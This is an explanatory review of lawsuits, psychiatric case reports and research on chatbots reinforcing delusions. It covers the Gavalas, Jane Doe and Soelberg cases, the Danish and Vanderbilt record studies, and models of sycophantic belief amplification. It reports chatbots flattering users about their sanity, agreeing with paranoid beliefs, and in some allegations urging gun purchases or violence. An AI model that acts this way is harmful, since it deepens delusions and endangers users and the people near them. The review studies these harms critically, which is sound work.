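Google also says that Gemini clarified that it was an AI. This may have done little good, because it was consistent with Gavalas's delusion that Gemini was his wife and an artificial superintelligence. He needed to hear that Gemini was not conscious or in captivity, and that there was no robot.

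The hotline referrals are a better defence. Beck reported for the news outlet Court Watch that Google, in a motion to dismiss the suit, wrote that Gemini had referred him to a crisis line several times, including in one of the last exchanges. Google also wrote that Gemini had tried to end a conversation for his safety, and that he had answered that it misunderstood him. Google's account and the father's can both be true, because they describe different messages from the same log. If so, Gemini gave safe responses but did not keep giving them.

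Gavalas had no documented history of mental health problems, according to The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit*, though this does not establish that he had been well. In January 2025 police arrested him on a charge of domestic violence against his wife, to which he pleaded not guilty. The arrest affidavit also mentions a history of domestic violence, Chow reports. In September he accepted an agreement under which prosecutors would drop the case if he met certain conditions, including having no access to weapons. In the weeks that followed, Gemini allegedly urged him to buy guns illegally. The charge suggests that the chatbot was not his only risk factor, though it does not show that he would have planned an attack without Gemini.

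Google made Gemini's memory automatic and persistent in August 2025, the month Gavalas began using the program. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, told Chow that this could have been a factor, since safeguards seem to weaken as conversations grow longer.

Joel Gavalas is seeking damages and a court order requiring Google to make Gemini shut down conversations when it detects self-harm, pass crises to human reviewers and avoid romantic "soulmate" framing. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* lists a first case management conference for 2 June 2026. No judge had ruled on Google's motion when Beck wrote, and there appears to have been no public ruling on the merits by early December 2026.

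### A stalking case without the chat logs

Jane Doe's complaint, filed in San Francisco on 9 April 2026, concerns threats and stalking by a former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur whom Edelson PC does not name. He used ChatGPT as a scientific colleague rather than a lover or friend, and eventually used it to judge his own sanity.

After months of heavy use, he believed he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. ChatGPT allegedly called it a "remarkable breakthrough". When the medical industry took no interest, the chatbot told him that powerful forces had noticed his work and described helicopters near his home as surveillance.

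In July 2025 Doe urged him to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a mental health professional. He replied by email that he had never met anyone qualified to assess him, and that ChatGPT scored him "as a level 10 in sanity". He also wrote that ChatGPT used to tell him he was "metabolically broken", but had changed its assessment after thousands of hours of consistent input. If this is accurate, the chatbot disagreed with him at first. He took the change as scientific confirmation, though all the input came from him.

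He also had ChatGPT write dozens of reports on Doe, styled as psychological assessments. One scored his integrity at 96% and hers at 26%. Another described her attempts to get him help as "weaponized concern". The reports made his accusations against Doe look professional, and he sent such material to her family, friends and business contacts. Soelberg's chatbot had made a similar accusation in private, telling him that his mother was an enemy.

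On 28 August 2025, OpenAI deactivated the user's account for activity in a category called "Mass Casualty Weapons" and rejected his appeal the same day. The next day it restored the account and apologised. Doe reported him on 13 November. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she says she heard nothing more. His threats grew more explicit over the following weeks. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial. On 8 April it ordered his release because the state had not moved him to a mental health facility in time.

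The evidence about OpenAI's conduct is fairly direct, since he copied Doe on his emails with the company and she has its reply to her own. The evidence about his conversations with ChatGPT is weaker because Doe has no access to the chat logs. Her lawyers rely on the reports he sent her, his descriptions of what ChatGPT told him and the changes she saw in him.

The complaint is also inconsistent in places. Its opening summary suggests that when an OpenAI employee restored the user's account, it already contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". But Doe knows of this title from a screenshot the user sent her around 25 September, four weeks after the account was restored, and a later passage treats it as a sign that things had got worse since then. The employee may therefore never have seen it. The summary also claims that ChatGPT encouraged the user's death threats, but the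 detailed account of them describes only one use of ChatGPT, to put a message he had already written into a simple code.

### Companion or source of information

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee, and prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, then 20. Ikner had reportedly confided in ChatGPT that he was lonely, depressed and bullied, and that his romantic advances had been rejected. But the main accusation in the lawsuits, which Florida's attorney general has made publicly, is that ChatGPT answered practical questions that helped him prepare. OpenAI has replied that ChatGPT gave factual information available from public sources and did not encourage violence.

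ChatGPT's alleged role in this case was mainly to supply information. The published accusations don't involve delusion or romance, and to respond safely, ChatGPT would have had to recognise why he was asking his questions. Madison Askins, a survivor, has sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in Tallahassee (*Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*). Florida also opened a criminal investigation into the company, then filed a civil suit on 1 June (Florida Attorney General's *Complaint*, 2026). Rinkerman (2026) describes the civil suit as the first by any state against OpenAI and its chief executive.

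A Texas case involves a chatbot that offered companionship but no practical help. In December 2024, two families sued Character Technologies, whose app, Character.AI, lets users talk to invented characters. One user, an autistic 17-year-old, had complained to a character about his parents' limits on his screen time. According to the lawsuit, the character replied that it was not surprised by news stories about children killing their parents after years of abuse. The reply treated killing one's parents as an understandable reaction to a family argument, although the boy had not announced a plan for the character to approve. Nobody died. Character Technologies and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle a group of cases that included Texas families, leaving the allegations untested.

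### The cases side by side

| Case | Relationship with the chatbot | Belief | Target | What the chatbot allegedly said | Prior illness | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soelberg | Best friend, declarations of love | People were spying on him and trying to kill him | Mother, killed | He was not crazy; her printer was a surveillance device | Already unstable, according to her estate | Two complaints; chats he posted himself |
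| Gavalas | Wife | Gemini was conscious and captive; agents were following him | Truck driver and witnesses; no attack took place | Destroy the truck and leave no witnesses | None documented | Complaint quoting chat logs |
| Doe's former boyfriend | Scientific colleague and judge of his sanity | He had a cure that powerful people wanted to stop | Former girlfriend, stalked and threatened | He was highly sane; she was abusive | Not established | Complaint without chat logs; emails and generated reports |
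| Texas teenager | Companion character | No delusion reported | Parents; nobody killed | Children killing their parents was no surprise | Autism, which is not an illness | Complaint; settled |
| Florida State University | Mainly a source of information | No delusion reported | People on campus, two killed | Answers to practical questions | Depression, by his own account | Complaints; state investigation |

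In all three cases involving a delusion, the chatbot allegedly reassured the user about his sanity. ChatGPT told Soelberg he was not crazy and gave Doe's former boyfriend a top score for sanity. Gemini dismissed Gavalas's doubt as a symptom. Chail had also asked whether he was mad, and his chatbot said it did not think so. Such reassurance may do more damage than agreement about a printer or a helicopter, because it also gives the user a reason to ignore relatives who think he is ill.

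The three men also came to see someone close to them as an enemy, and their chatbots allegedly agreed. All three believed they were being watched. Soelberg and Gavalas had something like a romance with their chatbots, while Doe's former boyfriend trusted ChatGPT as an expert. Only Gavalas's complaint quotes a chatbot giving instructions for violence.

Some of this similarity probably has nothing to do with chatbots. Fears of surveillance and of betrayal by relatives were common in paranoid delusions long before chatbots existed. The same law firm, Edelson PC, also filed a suit in each of the three cases, though another, Hagens Berman, represents Soelberg's own estate. A firm with a theory about how chatbots cause harm tends to take clients whose stories fit it and to tell them in similar ways.

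The lawsuits cannot show how often such violence happens, because a suit requires a serious injury, someone willing to sue and some trace of the conversations. Three suits would imply about six cases if half of all cases led to a suit, but 300 if only one in a hundred did. Counting suits can also overstate the number of cases, since the deaths of Adams and Soelberg produced two suits. None of these numbers would show how many of the attacks would have happened without the chatbots.

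The lawsuits also cannot show whether reassurance about sanity makes violence more likely, because lawyers select these cases for their outcomes. A fair test would compare these chat logs with those of people who had similar delusions and hurt nobody. If chatbots also told most of those people that they were not crazy, the reassurance would explain little about who becomes violent. The comparison should also include people whom a chatbot talked out of an attack, who have no reason to sue.

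## What psychiatrists have seen in patients

Doctors usually know details that a legal complaint leaves out, such as the patient's earlier illnesses, drug use, sleep, and whether the delusion faded with treatment. But they have published few cases. Of the 119 articles on chatbots and mental health harms that Diel and colleagues reviewed, only seven dealt specifically with psychosis. John Torous, a Boston psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, expected a wave of patients when the press began to write about "AI psychosis", but it never came, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026).

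### A woman who looked for her dead brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional called Ms. A. She had a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took an antidepressant and a stimulant, but she had never been psychotic or manic. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. When she was badly short of sleep after being on call, she started using GPT-4o and asked it whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

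ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother, but it also listed traces of him online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were becoming real. She kept pressing it through another sleepless night and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy", which is close to asking for fiction. As her conviction grew, it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could talk to her brother.

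Her delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and the antidepressant. She went back to ChatGPT and named it Alfred, after Batman's butler. Three months later, having slept little because of air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and now also believed ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three more days in hospital.

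Augustin and colleagues write that she relapsed when she returned to the chatbot after stopping antipsychotics. The order of events is right, but the chatbot is probably the weakest of the possible causes. By then she was using a newer ChatGPT model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues write that the second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. She was also short of sleep, back on a stimulant and no longer taking an antipsychotic, any of which could have contributed.

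The evidence that the chatbot contributed is stronger for the first episode, because in the logs it reinforced the patient's belief for hours beforehand. Pierre and colleagues conclude that it helped the delusions to form. But the patient had also been taking a stimulant, had barely slept and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved in the case, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause.

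### Mania after a night of drugs

The man who asked ChatGPT whether he had created a parallel universe was in his thirties and had no psychiatric history. Before he fell ill, he took psilocybin (the hallucinogen in magic mushrooms), ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. He slept about five hours in total over the next six nights. He came to believe that his brain had been perfected, and his partner and a friend took him to an emergency department.

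He later gave Shah and Morrin the transcript of his conversation. When he asked whether he had "completed life", ChatGPT congratulated him on completing "Level 1 of Enlightenment". It also offered ideas for promoting his revelations to the public. He was manic when he asked what mania was, and ChatGPT answered that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was "checking in", which it called a strength. It treated his question as evidence that he was not manic.

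The transcript doesn't show him asking for such flattery, though he may have done so in another chat. After he recovered, he gave the same prompt to a different model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor.

The hospital put "no ChatGPT" in his care plan. He also received an antipsychotic, sleeping tablets and psychological therapy, and was no longer taking drugs, so it is hard to tell from his improvement whether the ban had any effect. Shah and Morrin consider his drug use the more likely cause of the episode and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. There is better evidence that the chatbot interfered with his treatment, since he cited its advice when he first refused the antipsychotic.

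A third patient was a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of chatbot messages on her phone, going back three months. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports that the chatbot falsely told her that somebody she liked returned her feelings, and that its answers about past lives suggested she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with grandiose delusions and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. But she also had a cold, a low fever, fluctuating confusion and total insomnia, so her doctors had to look for a physical illness as well.

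None of the three reports describes a patient attacking someone else. But a delusion that endangers only the user can still be fatal. For example, a 2026 lawsuit over Jonathan Gavalas's death alleges that he believed he could join Gemini by dying.

### Twenty cases from the press

The best-known collection of cases comes from a group led by Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London. It grew from about 15 cases in *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) to 17 in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* and 20 in the full paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. These are versions of one collection, so adding them would count the same people several times.

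Three kinds of belief recurred: that the user had received a spiritual revelation, that the chatbot was conscious or a god, and that it loved the user. People often began with practical tasks and gradually became fixated. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) re-examines the cases and adds a fourth kind, delusions of persecution. It cites one user who wanted revenge and whose chatbot replied, "You should want blood." The reply plainly validates violence, but the case comes from a press account, without a medical examination like Ms. A's.

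The missing medical histories limit what anyone can conclude from the 20 cases. Tong and colleagues list several possible explanations. A person might already have a psychotic illness or mood disorder in which AI has become a theme. Stress connected with AI might have triggered psychosis in a vulnerable person. Or the person might hold a strong mistaken belief, reinforced by the chatbot, without being psychotic. The reports don't allow a reader to tell these explanations apart reliably. Morrin and colleagues judged that the evidence pointed to chatbots reinforcing delusional beliefs rather than causing new schizophrenia.

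### A search of Danish case notes

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. He and two colleagues, Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen, have since looked for such cases in the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric service records. They screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

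The search, which allowed for misspellings, found 181 notes about 126 patients, according to PsyPost. Two of the researchers read the notes and agreed on 38 patients whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences. Only 11 of the 38 had worsened delusions. The other problems included suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and mania. Some patients seemed to benefit from using chatbots to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

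All of these people were already psychiatric patients, and some would have got worse anyway. A case note can record that a patient's delusions grew while he was talking to ChatGPT, but not how he would have fared that month without it. The researchers say they have not demonstrated a causal link.

Østergaard thinks the 38 are "the tip of the iceberg", because staff may not ask about chatbots or write down the answer. That seems plausible, but staff may also have sometimes recorded chatbot use because it was new and striking, even though it had made little difference. Østergaard accepts that greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the rise in such notes.

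### Four roles for a chatbot

Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous proposed in 2026 that doctors ask what part the chatbot played in a case instead of whether the case is "AI psychosis". They distinguish four roles.

| Role | What the chatbot does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Triggers psychotic symptoms in someone who has never had them | Ms. A's first episode |
| Amplifier | Worsens symptoms that a person already has | The 11 Danish patients with worsened delusions |
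| Coauthor | Develops a harmful story with the user over many messages | Jaswant Singh Chail, in Torous's view |
| Object | Becomes the subject of the delusion | Ms. A's belief that ChatGPT was taking over her phone |

The chatbot's role affects how much removing it would help. Torous describes a person developing schizophrenia who decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Here the chatbot is the object of the delusion, and the illness would probably continue without it. His other example is a patient who has been managing an existing illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night. Removing that chatbot might help a lot.

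Real patients don't fit the scheme neatly. Ms. A appears twice in the table, and she could appear a third time under coauthor because her story about her brother developed over a night of messages. Her first episode fits Torous's definition of a catalyst case, which requires that the patient had no earlier psychotic illness. It may not fit the definition used by Augustin and colleagues, who refer to "previously healthy individuals", because she was already being treated for depression and anxiety. The man who had taken drugs is also hard to classify. His chatbot seems to have amplified a mania that was already under way, but Torous reserves the amplifier role for patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions, and he had none.

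Torous uses Chail as his example of a coauthor case and says the chatbot helped turn the plan from an idea into action. The label fits the three weeks of messages, but Chail was already acting on the plan when he joined Replika.

Doctors at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee applied the scheme to a larger group. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. Among those with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, they found 28 whose chatbot use appeared to have made their psychosis worse. Their raters assigned 18 cases to the amplifier role, six to the object role and three to the catalyst role, and could not classify one.

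They found no cases in which the chatbot was a coauthor of the delusion. Some may have been missed, because doctors' notes rarely preserve enough of a conversation to show a story developing. The chatbot was also assigned only one role per patient, so one that helped write a delusion might still have been recorded as an amplifier.

Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, but the raters identified the chatbot as a catalyst in only three cases. At least 14 people therefore had a first episode that the raters did not attribute to the chatbot. Twenty-four of the 28 had previously received outpatient psychiatric treatment, and 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be particularly vulnerable early in a psychotic illness, when symptoms are emerging.

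The 28 patients are about one in 7,700 of everyone whose notes were searched, and the 11 Danish patients with worsened delusions are about one in 4,900. Both are minimum figures, and they are fairly close given how differently the two teams worked. Bergson and colleagues also say their rate converges with OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% of weekly users. This comparison is weak, because OpenAI's percentage is about five times as high and counts people with possible symptoms whether or not ChatGPT had affected them.

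### Radio, television and the air loom

People have had delusions about machines for at least two centuries, and this is the main objection to blaming chatbots. In 1810 the London apothecary John Haslam described James Tilly Matthews, who believed that an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) traces such delusions from Matthews's case to those about hacked phones. In Slovenian records from 1881 to 2000, delusions of influence and control rose significantly after radio and television arrived. In a recent American group, 104 of 201 patients with delusions had one involving technology.

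Psychiatrists generally think that fears of surveillance and control persist across generations, and that patients explain them with the technology of their time. On this view, had Soelberg lived in 1950, he might still have believed that his mother was plotting against him, perhaps with a radio instead of a printer. Some patients have had delusions about the internet without ever having used it. Similarly, besides the 28 patients harmed by chatbots, the Vanderbilt records include another 28 whose delusions involved AI but whose notes showed no chatbot use. A delusion about AI is therefore poor evidence that talking to an AI helped to produce it.

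Torous says he can convincingly tell a patient that the television is not talking to them, because television is a one-way medium, but he can't say that about a chatbot, which does answer. Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist quoted by the Pulitzer Center, thinks that for the first time "the delusions are now happening with the machines".

A chatbot can also add material that the user did not have, whereas people who see a secret message in a television broadcast have to invent the message themselves. Soelberg reportedly asked ChatGPT to search a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages, and it claimed to find references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. Ms. A's chatbot likewise gave her a list of her brother's digital traces.

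This reply answers the claim that chatbots are just the latest technology to appear in delusions, as radio once did. It is much weaker against the claim that the person would have become deluded anyway. A chatbot could make a delusion more detailed and direct it at a particular relative without causing psychosis in anyone who would otherwise have stayed well, though for the relative that change might be what matters. Bokhari and colleagues leave open whether AI changes the form of delusions or only their vocabulary. They also warn that the vocabulary view is hard to disprove, since any new machine that turns up in a delusion seems to confirm it.

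### What a better study would need to compare

The Vanderbilt study is a cohort study, which draws on a defined group of people over a period of time. But it doesn't compare chatbot users with non-users, so it can't show whether users became psychotic more often. Its finding about first episodes may also have arisen because doctors tend to take a fuller history when they first meet a patient, and might be more likely to ask about ChatGPT then. Of the 28 cases, 24 date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but far more people were using chatbots by then.

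To test whether chatbots act as a catalyst for psychosis, researchers would have to record chatbot use in a very large number of people who are well and see who develops psychosis. Suppose that three in 10,000 young adults become psychotic in a year and that heavy chatbot use doubles the risk. By the standard sample-size formula, a study would have to follow about 78,000 heavy users and as many other people for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

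A case-control study would be far cheaper. It would compare the earlier chatbot use of people who have just become psychotic with that of similar people who are well. If 30% of the healthy group were heavy users, about 140 people in each group would be enough to detect the same doubling of risk.

Either design would have to account for the possibility that the illness leads to the chatbot use. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may sleep badly, avoid friends and spend the night typing to a chatbot. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026), a survey of 1,003 young adults, found some sign of this. Those at elevated risk of psychosis were more likely to use chatbots intensively and to treat them as friends, therapists or partners. Because the survey took place at one point in time, it can't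 show whether the risk or the chatbot use came first. Dated chat logs that begin before the first symptoms could show the order.

Researchers would also have to account for drugs, family history and earlier illness. Sleep is harder to handle. If insomnia comes first and leads to both the chatbot use and the psychosis, they should adjust for it. If the chatbot keeps people awake and the lost sleep makes them psychotic, adjusting for sleep would hide part of the harm. They would need to know whether the sleeplessness or the chatbot use came first each night.

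As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a cohort or case-control study that makes this comparison. Violence would be even harder to study because few people attack anyone, even among those who become psychotic. A study large enough to link chatbots to psychosis could still be much too small to link them to killings.

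## How a false belief grows between user and chatbot

Doctors and lawyers usually meet a delusion after it has done damage, and can only partly reconstruct how it began. The leading explanation is a feedback loop. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, call it bidirectional belief amplification: the hypothesis that user and chatbot each make the other's next message more delusional. (In folie à deux, two closely connected people share a delusion.)

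### One turn of the loop

The man who thinks his uncle is spying on him could start such a loop by writing, "His car was outside again. I think he's keeping a log of when I come and go." The chatbot might answer, "If he's keeping a log of when you come and go, that explains why he wanted your spare key in March. He's tracking your movements."

The reply repeats the man's guess about a log in his own words, but agrees with it and leaves out his "I think." It also adds a personal detail, the spare key, which he had mentioned weeks earlier for another reason. When he writes again, the model continues a conversation in which the log is stated as fact and the key is presented as evidence for it.

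The man now has two pieces of evidence instead of one, although he supplied both himself. If he answers "I knew the key was part of it", the chatbot has a firmer statement to agree with, even though the conversation has added no new information about the uncle.

Stein-Erik Soelberg's conversations with ChatGPT reportedly included a similar step. Soelberg told ChatGPT that his mother had reacted angrily when he switched off a printer they shared. ChatGPT treated her anger as evidence against her, calling her response "disproportionate and aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset", according to a press account that Augustin and colleagues cite.

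The loop can also break at any point. The chatbot could ask who else parks on that street, or the man could remember that he gave his uncle the key so somebody could feed the cat.

### The amplification spiral

Augustin and colleagues divide the chatbot's side of this process into three parts: linguistic alignment, hyperpersonalized generation and sycophancy. They propose that the three combine into an "amplification spiral", a phrase they take from people who have experienced it.

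In linguistic alignment, the chatbot copies the form of the user's language, such as its vocabulary and sentence structure. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 models continue existing dialogues. The models moved towards their partner's style in message length, use of small grammatical words and repetition of names.

People may also adapt to the chatbot. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) measured adaptation in both directions in 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o. The study counted words such as "I", "you" and "the", and checked whether each message resembled the one before it more than a message from an unrelated conversation. GPT-4o adapted most in its first reply and then held steady at a lower level. Users moved towards the model gradually, mainly in their use of "I" and "you", but their shift was small, and similarity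 rose in only 50.2% of conversations. The evidence for mirroring is therefore much stronger for the model than for users.

Gemini may have matched Jonathan Gavalas's writing style. When he panicked because he could not reach Xia, his name for the chatbot, it replaced its usual long replies with short sentences like his own.

Augustin and colleagues also include "semantic leakage", in which a word in the prompt brings irrelevant associations into the answer. When asked to complete a sentence about the job of a man who likes yellow, GPT-4o wrote that he was a school bus driver. In a conversation full of words like "log" and "tracking", surveillance might similarly come up in an answer about something else. But people often copy each other's style without becoming deluded, and nobody has yet tested whether closer alignment makes delusions more likely.

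In hyperpersonalized generation, the chatbot produces new content from the user's own ideas and history, as with the spare key. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, found signs of this in the conversations of 19 people who reported harm from chatbots. The chatbot summarised what the user had said in 36.3% of its messages, and told users that they or their ideas had grand significance in 37.5%. It often did both together. One user suggested that an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient, and the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy".

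A chatbot can elaborate on a false belief for as long as the user keeps writing, while a friend would eventually get tired or change the subject. One 47-year-old man with no previous mental illness spent more than 300 hours in such conversations with a chatbot, according to a media report.

In this scheme, sycophancy means only agreeing with the user and not challenging them. It is the most researched part of the scheme, and Augustin and colleagues think it may also matter most. They cite work by Dubois and colleagues suggesting that models become more sycophantic when users express more certainty and write in the first person. The loop could therefore accelerate as agreement makes a user more certain, the user stops writing "I think", and these firmer statements draw more agreement.

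Augustin and colleagues call the spiral a hypothesis. There is separate evidence for each of its three parts, but none yet that the parts combine to produce delusions. They also write that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

The spiral also does not explain why so few people are affected. Chatbots copy the style and praise the questions of people who ask about spreadsheets, too. Yet in an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which the review also cites, severe distortion of reality occurred in fewer than one in 1,000. Much of the difference must lie with the user. For example, people with psychosis tend to reach firm conclusions on little evidence, and isolation or lack of sleep may make anyone more vulnerable.

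The parts will also be hard to test separately, because one reply usually combines several of them. In the line about the spare key, the chatbot both elaborates the man's suspicion and agrees with it. A fair test would include replies that use personal details without agreeing, such as one reminding the man that handing over the key was his own idea.

### A simulation with two models

Dohnány and colleagues simulated the loop with two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One copy played an employee with a set level of paranoia. The other played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from one that asked questions to one that reinforced paranoia. Every conversation began with the employee wondering whether the team had deliberately left them out of lunch, and lasted ten turns. Another copy of the model then rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

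Across 300 conversations, ten for each pairing of employee and chatbot, either speaker's paranoia predicted paranoia in the other's next message. The coefficient was 0.450 from employee to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to employee. Both figures control for the pairing, the point in the conversation and each speaker's own earlier paranoia.

Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users reveal little about human thinking. The "employee" was also a program that continues text, and such a program can easily follow a growing suspicion with a stronger one. Its instructions also set how paranoid it should be. A real employee can sleep on the problem, ask a colleague about it or be invited to lunch the next day.

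The simulation is better evidence about the chatbot, which did adapt to a paranoid partner. But some of the personas had instructions to encourage paranoia, so the results don't show how often an ordinary chatbot would do so without such instructions.

### What confirmation does to people

Experimental evidence suggests that a chatbot's replies can make real people surer of a mistake. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, gave 557 people a puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they could revise their guess. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but "goes up by two" also fits 2, 4, 6.

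Some participants used a chatbot instructed to show only sequences that fitted their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. Others used one with no instructions about which sequences to choose, or one that showed random even numbers.

| Chatbot's sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
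| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. It raised confidence by only about five points. Its main effect was to keep most participants from seeing the sequences that would have made them doubt their guesses.

Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically why a reasonable person can be misled this way. Someone who treats each example as independent evidence will rightly become more confident as the examples fit their guess. Their mistake is assuming that the examples come from the world, when the chatbot has picked them to match that guess.

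Suppose 100 men each think there is a 20% chance that an uncle is spying on them. Twenty ask a chatbot about the suspicion, and 80 ask about an innocent explanation. If the chatbot keeps supplying evidence for whatever each man proposed, 20 of them end up almost certain of the spying and 80 almost certain that there is none. The average belief is still 20%, so the group as a whole has learned nothing, even though each man feels he has learned something. The result would probably be worse in practice, because people are more likely to ask about a fear than about an innocent explanation.

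Every sequence in the experiment obeyed the true rule, so the chatbot misled people without telling them anything false. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with a simulated user who reasons perfectly, forcing the sycophantic chatbot to be factual reduced the spiralling but did not eliminate it. So a chatbot could strengthen the man's suspicion using only true facts about his uncle's car.

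Chandra and colleagues' result comes from a formal model with no human participants. Batista and Griffiths studied people, but only for about five minutes and on a puzzle with no personal stakes. A belief about one's own family might be harder to shift, or it might grow faster because the person badly wants an answer.

### Four pathways in real conversations

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the loop in 390,447 messages between chatbots and 19 users, most of whom came through a support group or journalists. A language model flagged each message that endorsed an impossible or extremely implausible idea. "Delusional" here refers to those messages and is not a diagnosis. Such messages made up 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots'.

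The statistical model contains four pathways by which one delusional message can make a later one more likely:

- Belief mirroring runs from user to chatbot. The man writes that his uncle keeps a log, and the chatbot's next messages are more likely to endorse the idea.
- Belief reinforcement runs from chatbot to user. The chatbot endorses the log, and the man is more likely to bring it up again as a fact.
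- Belief entrenchment runs from the user to the same user later. Once people have stated a belief, they tend to stick to it.
- Self-consistency maintenance runs from the chatbot to its own later messages. A model that learned to continue text plausibly will tend not to contradict what it has already written.

The model works in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For any message, the model has

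log-odds = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the speaker's baseline, before any delusional message has appeared in the conversation. The first z is the influence built up by the other party's delusional messages, and the second is the influence of the speaker's own. Each β measures how strongly that influence counts. At each of the speaker's turns, the built-up influence changes according to

new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + u)

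where u is the number of new delusional messages on that pathway and λ sets how quickly their influence fades. The half-life, the number of turns in which influence falls by half, is ln 2 ÷ λ. Everything returns to zero when a new conversation begins.

The first two columns of figures below are the estimates by Mehta and colleagues, and the other two are calculated from them with the formula. The effect on the next turn is smaller than β because the model applies the decay once before a message has any effect.

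| Pathway | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Added log-odds on the next turn | Total added over all later turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 1.61 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 3.95 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.02 |

### A worked example

The baseline is −2.57 for the chatbot and −2.98 for the user. As probabilities, these are about 7% and 5%.

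Suppose the man sends one delusional message. The log-odds of a delusional reply from the chatbot rise by 1.25 to −1.32, so the chance of one goes from 7% to 21%. If the reply endorses his belief, the chance that his next message is delusional is about 16%. If it doesn't, the chance is about 10%, because his own earlier message still has some effect.

Suppose he then drops the subject and asks about dinner. The chatbot's second reply has a 21% chance of being delusional if it endorsed the belief the first time, compared with 9% if it did not. On these estimates, a chatbot's first agreement matters partly because it makes a second more likely, even without further encouragement from the user.

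The user's influence on the chatbot starts out stronger than the reverse but fades faster. The two are equal when

5.68 × e^(−1.51t) = 1.25 × e^(−0.86t)

which gives t = ln(5.68 ÷ 1.25) ÷ (1.51 − 0.86), or about 2.3 turns. In whole turns, the user's message has the larger effect on the first and second, and the chatbot's has the larger effect from the third.

At this crossover, both effects are small. Each adds only about 0.17 to the log-odds, which raises the odds by less than a fifth. Over all later turns, a delusional message from the user still affects the chatbot more (1.61) than one from the chatbot affects the user (0.92). The chatbots in the sample partly offset this difference by endorsing delusions nearly twice as often as users did.

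The model tracks what people write, so a half-life of less than one turn also doesn't mean that the man stops believing in the log after a message or two. Someone can hold a delusion for years and still spend most of an evening asking about recipes.

### The test against a one-way model

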